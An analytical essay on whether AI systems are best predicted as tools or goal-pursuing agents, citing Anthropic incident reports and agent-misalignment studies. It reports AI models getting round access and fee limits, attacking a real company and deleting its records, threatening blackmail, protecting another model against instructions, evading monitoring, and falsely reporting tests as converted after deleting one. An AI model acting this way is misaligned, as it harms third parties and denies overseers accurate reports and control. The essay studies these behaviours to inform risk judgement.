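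The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more specifically that people who fear AI project a human desire for dominance onto machines. He says human intelligence came with a drive to dominate because it evolved among competing animals. In his view, intelligence itself is only the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it does not create the goal of ruling others.

This is a good objection to the rebel robots of films. It works less well against the arguments of AI safety researchers, many of whom also separate intelligence from goals, as Bostrom and Armstrong do in the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes from this premise that a clever machine need not want power, while these researchers conclude that it need not want what is good for people.

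Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, argued in 2008 that anthropomorphism also breeds false comfort. People may assume that an intelligent system would stop where any decent person would stop. Yudkowsky's argument for risk does not require an AI to hate anyone. An AI might harm people simply because they consist of atoms that it could use for something else. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

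1. A system is very good at pursuing some goal.
2. The goal leaves out something that people care about.
3. The system can pursue the goal better with more resources, and worse if somebody corrects it or switches it off.
4. It therefore tends to gather resources and avoid correction, unless something in its goals or its design prevents this.

The argument depends on the machine having goals, but not on it having ambition, resentment or feelings. Pinker's best reply, to the second claim, is that a machine that ruined everything else to reach one goal would be stupid, because balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. For example, a system able to run a factory should understand that its owner doesn't want it to destroy the town.

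The disagreement is about whether a system that understands what people want will act on it. Anthropic's security incidents are some evidence that it may not, because the models involved could reason about harm but didn't reliably act on that reasoning. One model correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Another kept going when researchers reran its work with clearer signs that the systems were real, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

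Pinker's point about evolution is also incomplete, because AI models learn from human writing. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes that Claude learned to threaten blackmail from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If its explanation is right, a machine can learn to imitate human motives without having evolved. Some of the fears that Berent calls irrational would also have helped produce the behaviour that people feared.

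### Two mistakes about programs

An AI program can act in ways that nobody predicted. People who see AI as a tool often say that computers "only do what they have been programmed to do", which is true in one sense, but a program can be written to learn. In 2013, for example, the company DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. Its engineers programmed it to learn how to raise the score, and it worked out the tactics through trial and error. What such a program learns also depends on its environment, so a small change there can lead to behaviour that nobody planned.

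People who see AI as an agent can make a different mistake by assuming that any intelligent action must have a conscious self behind it. This is a sensible guess about humans and familiar animals, but a program can pursue a high score without feeling anything.

The second mistake can cause calm as well as fear. Someone who believes that only conscious beings have goals and that software is not conscious will conclude that software can't work against its users. The Atari program is a counterexample. It would shoot a character if that earned points, and it would need no ill will to do so.

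### Which view predicts what current systems do?

One way to judge the two views is by how well each predicts AI behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides some test cases. Claude models took four kinds of unintended action. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

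Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Someone who thinks of Claude as a tool would expect it to stop at the fee and report an error, as an ordinary program does. People are more likely to predict the workaround if they take what Dennett calls the intentional stance and ask what Claude is trying to achieve and what stands in its way.

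Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. A person who did this might want attention, a reward or revenge. Claude's instructions were to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and filling in a form is an obvious task for a page that has one. In this case, viewing Claude as a tool works fairly well, because the instructions explain most of what happened and looking for a human motive would mislead an investigator.

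Taken together, the cases suggest comparing three views rather than two:

| What Anthropic reported | An ordinary tool | An agent with goals but no human motives | An agent with human motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude worked around fees and access limits | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |
| In the four security incidents, it showed no goals beyond the assigned task | Expected | Expected | Unexpected if it wanted power or freedom |
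| In some case studies, models acted on a motive of their own against instructions | Unexpected | Unexpected, unless training produced the motive | Expected |

The middle view does best on the first two rows. The third row comes from case studies in which, as Anthropic puts it, a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example to protect another model. Anyone certain that AI can't behave as if it had human motives would have been wrong about these cases. But imitation is enough to explain the behavior, so it is not much evidence that models feel loyalty.

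The table leaves out the many sessions in which an assistant does what its user asked, because Anthropic was looking for misbehaviour and a company has no reason to publish a report on a model that stopped at a paywall. Someone who sees the assistant as a tool may predict most sessions correctly but be wrong about the few that do damage.

### Why a model's own account is poor evidence

Anthropic's first interpretation of the security incidents was itself a mistake about what a model believed. In July 2026 the company described three of them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based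 only on what Claude said.

Its researchers changed their minds after doing experiments. In one, they showed fresh copies of a model single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The researchers also edited the evidence and reran the model to see whether its actions changed. This tests a claim about what a system is trying to do without relying on the system's explanation.

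Anthropic's findings also show why people should judge agency, experience and human motives separately. The models showed agency by planning and persisting for hours. The experiments don't show that Claude had any guilt to avoid, although "biased reasoning" sounds like a human weakness and a person who reasoned this way might be trying to avoid guilt. A developer who wants to prevent another incident needs to know when the reasoning goes wrong, and can learn that without settling whether Claude has experiences.

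### How much fear is too much?

Showing that a view of AI is biased requires a benchmark. A reasonable one is whether people who hold the view consistently expect a given kind of harm to occur more or less often than their information justifies. Researchers could ask people with each view how often a particular system will do a particular thing, then compare their forecasts with the measured rate.

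Anthropic's October report can't serve as this benchmark because it shows that certain behaviours occur, but not how often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs with such behaviour.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports rates from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about the same share. One agent, asked to convert a set of software tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted.

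By this standard, a developer who expects to be deceived in every third session is too fearful, and one who expects it never to happen is too calm, even though the second forecast would be right 98 per cent of the time. If each session carried the same 2 per cent risk of serious misrepresentation, someone who used a coding agent 50 times would have a 64 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. Whether to check every result depends on how much damage a false report could do, so two developers with the same forecast can reasonably take different precautions.

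Rates also go out of date. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. That counts against assuming that each new model will behave worse than the last, though Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour. Anthropic's testing before release had also not revealed that the original incidents could happen, which counts against calm.

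No such benchmark exists for the fear of an AI takeover that Berent discusses, because a takeover would happen at most once. Researchers can only test factors that affect how likely it is, such as whether models resist correction or acquire goals that nobody gave them. A person could be right about all of these factors and still be far too frightened or far too calm about a takeover.

### The deleted files again

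The developer whose assistant followed a link out of a temporary folder and deleted the documents can now ask better questions than whether the assistant is an agent or a tool.

In a similar incident, one of Anthropic's, the model that attacked a real company also deleted some of the company's records. It had treated the company as a permitted target because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise and the company's name matched the fictional target's. The coding assistant may have made a similar error by treating whatever it could reach from the temporary folder as part of that folder. When researchers gave Claude added clues that the attack was not authorised, it went ahead much less often. The developer could therefore try telling the assistant which folders it must never touch, and should also remove its permission to delete them in case it finds a way around the instruction.

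The apology is a poor guide to what the assistant will do next. If Anthropic's researchers could misjudge a model by trusting its written reasoning, a developer has even less reason to trust a one-sentence apology. The developer can estimate the risk to the files without knowing whether the assistant can feel regret, though that may matter for how people ought to treat it.

The developer could test this by making 100 disposable copies of a folder, putting different kinds of link in them, and asking the assistant to empty each one. If it deleted the wrong files in 20 of them, fear would be justified. If it made no mistakes, the developer could relax somewhat, but an assistant that failed 3 per cent of the time would still pass the test about one time in 20. The assistant might also be more careful in a folder that looks like a test than in one full of somebody's documents.
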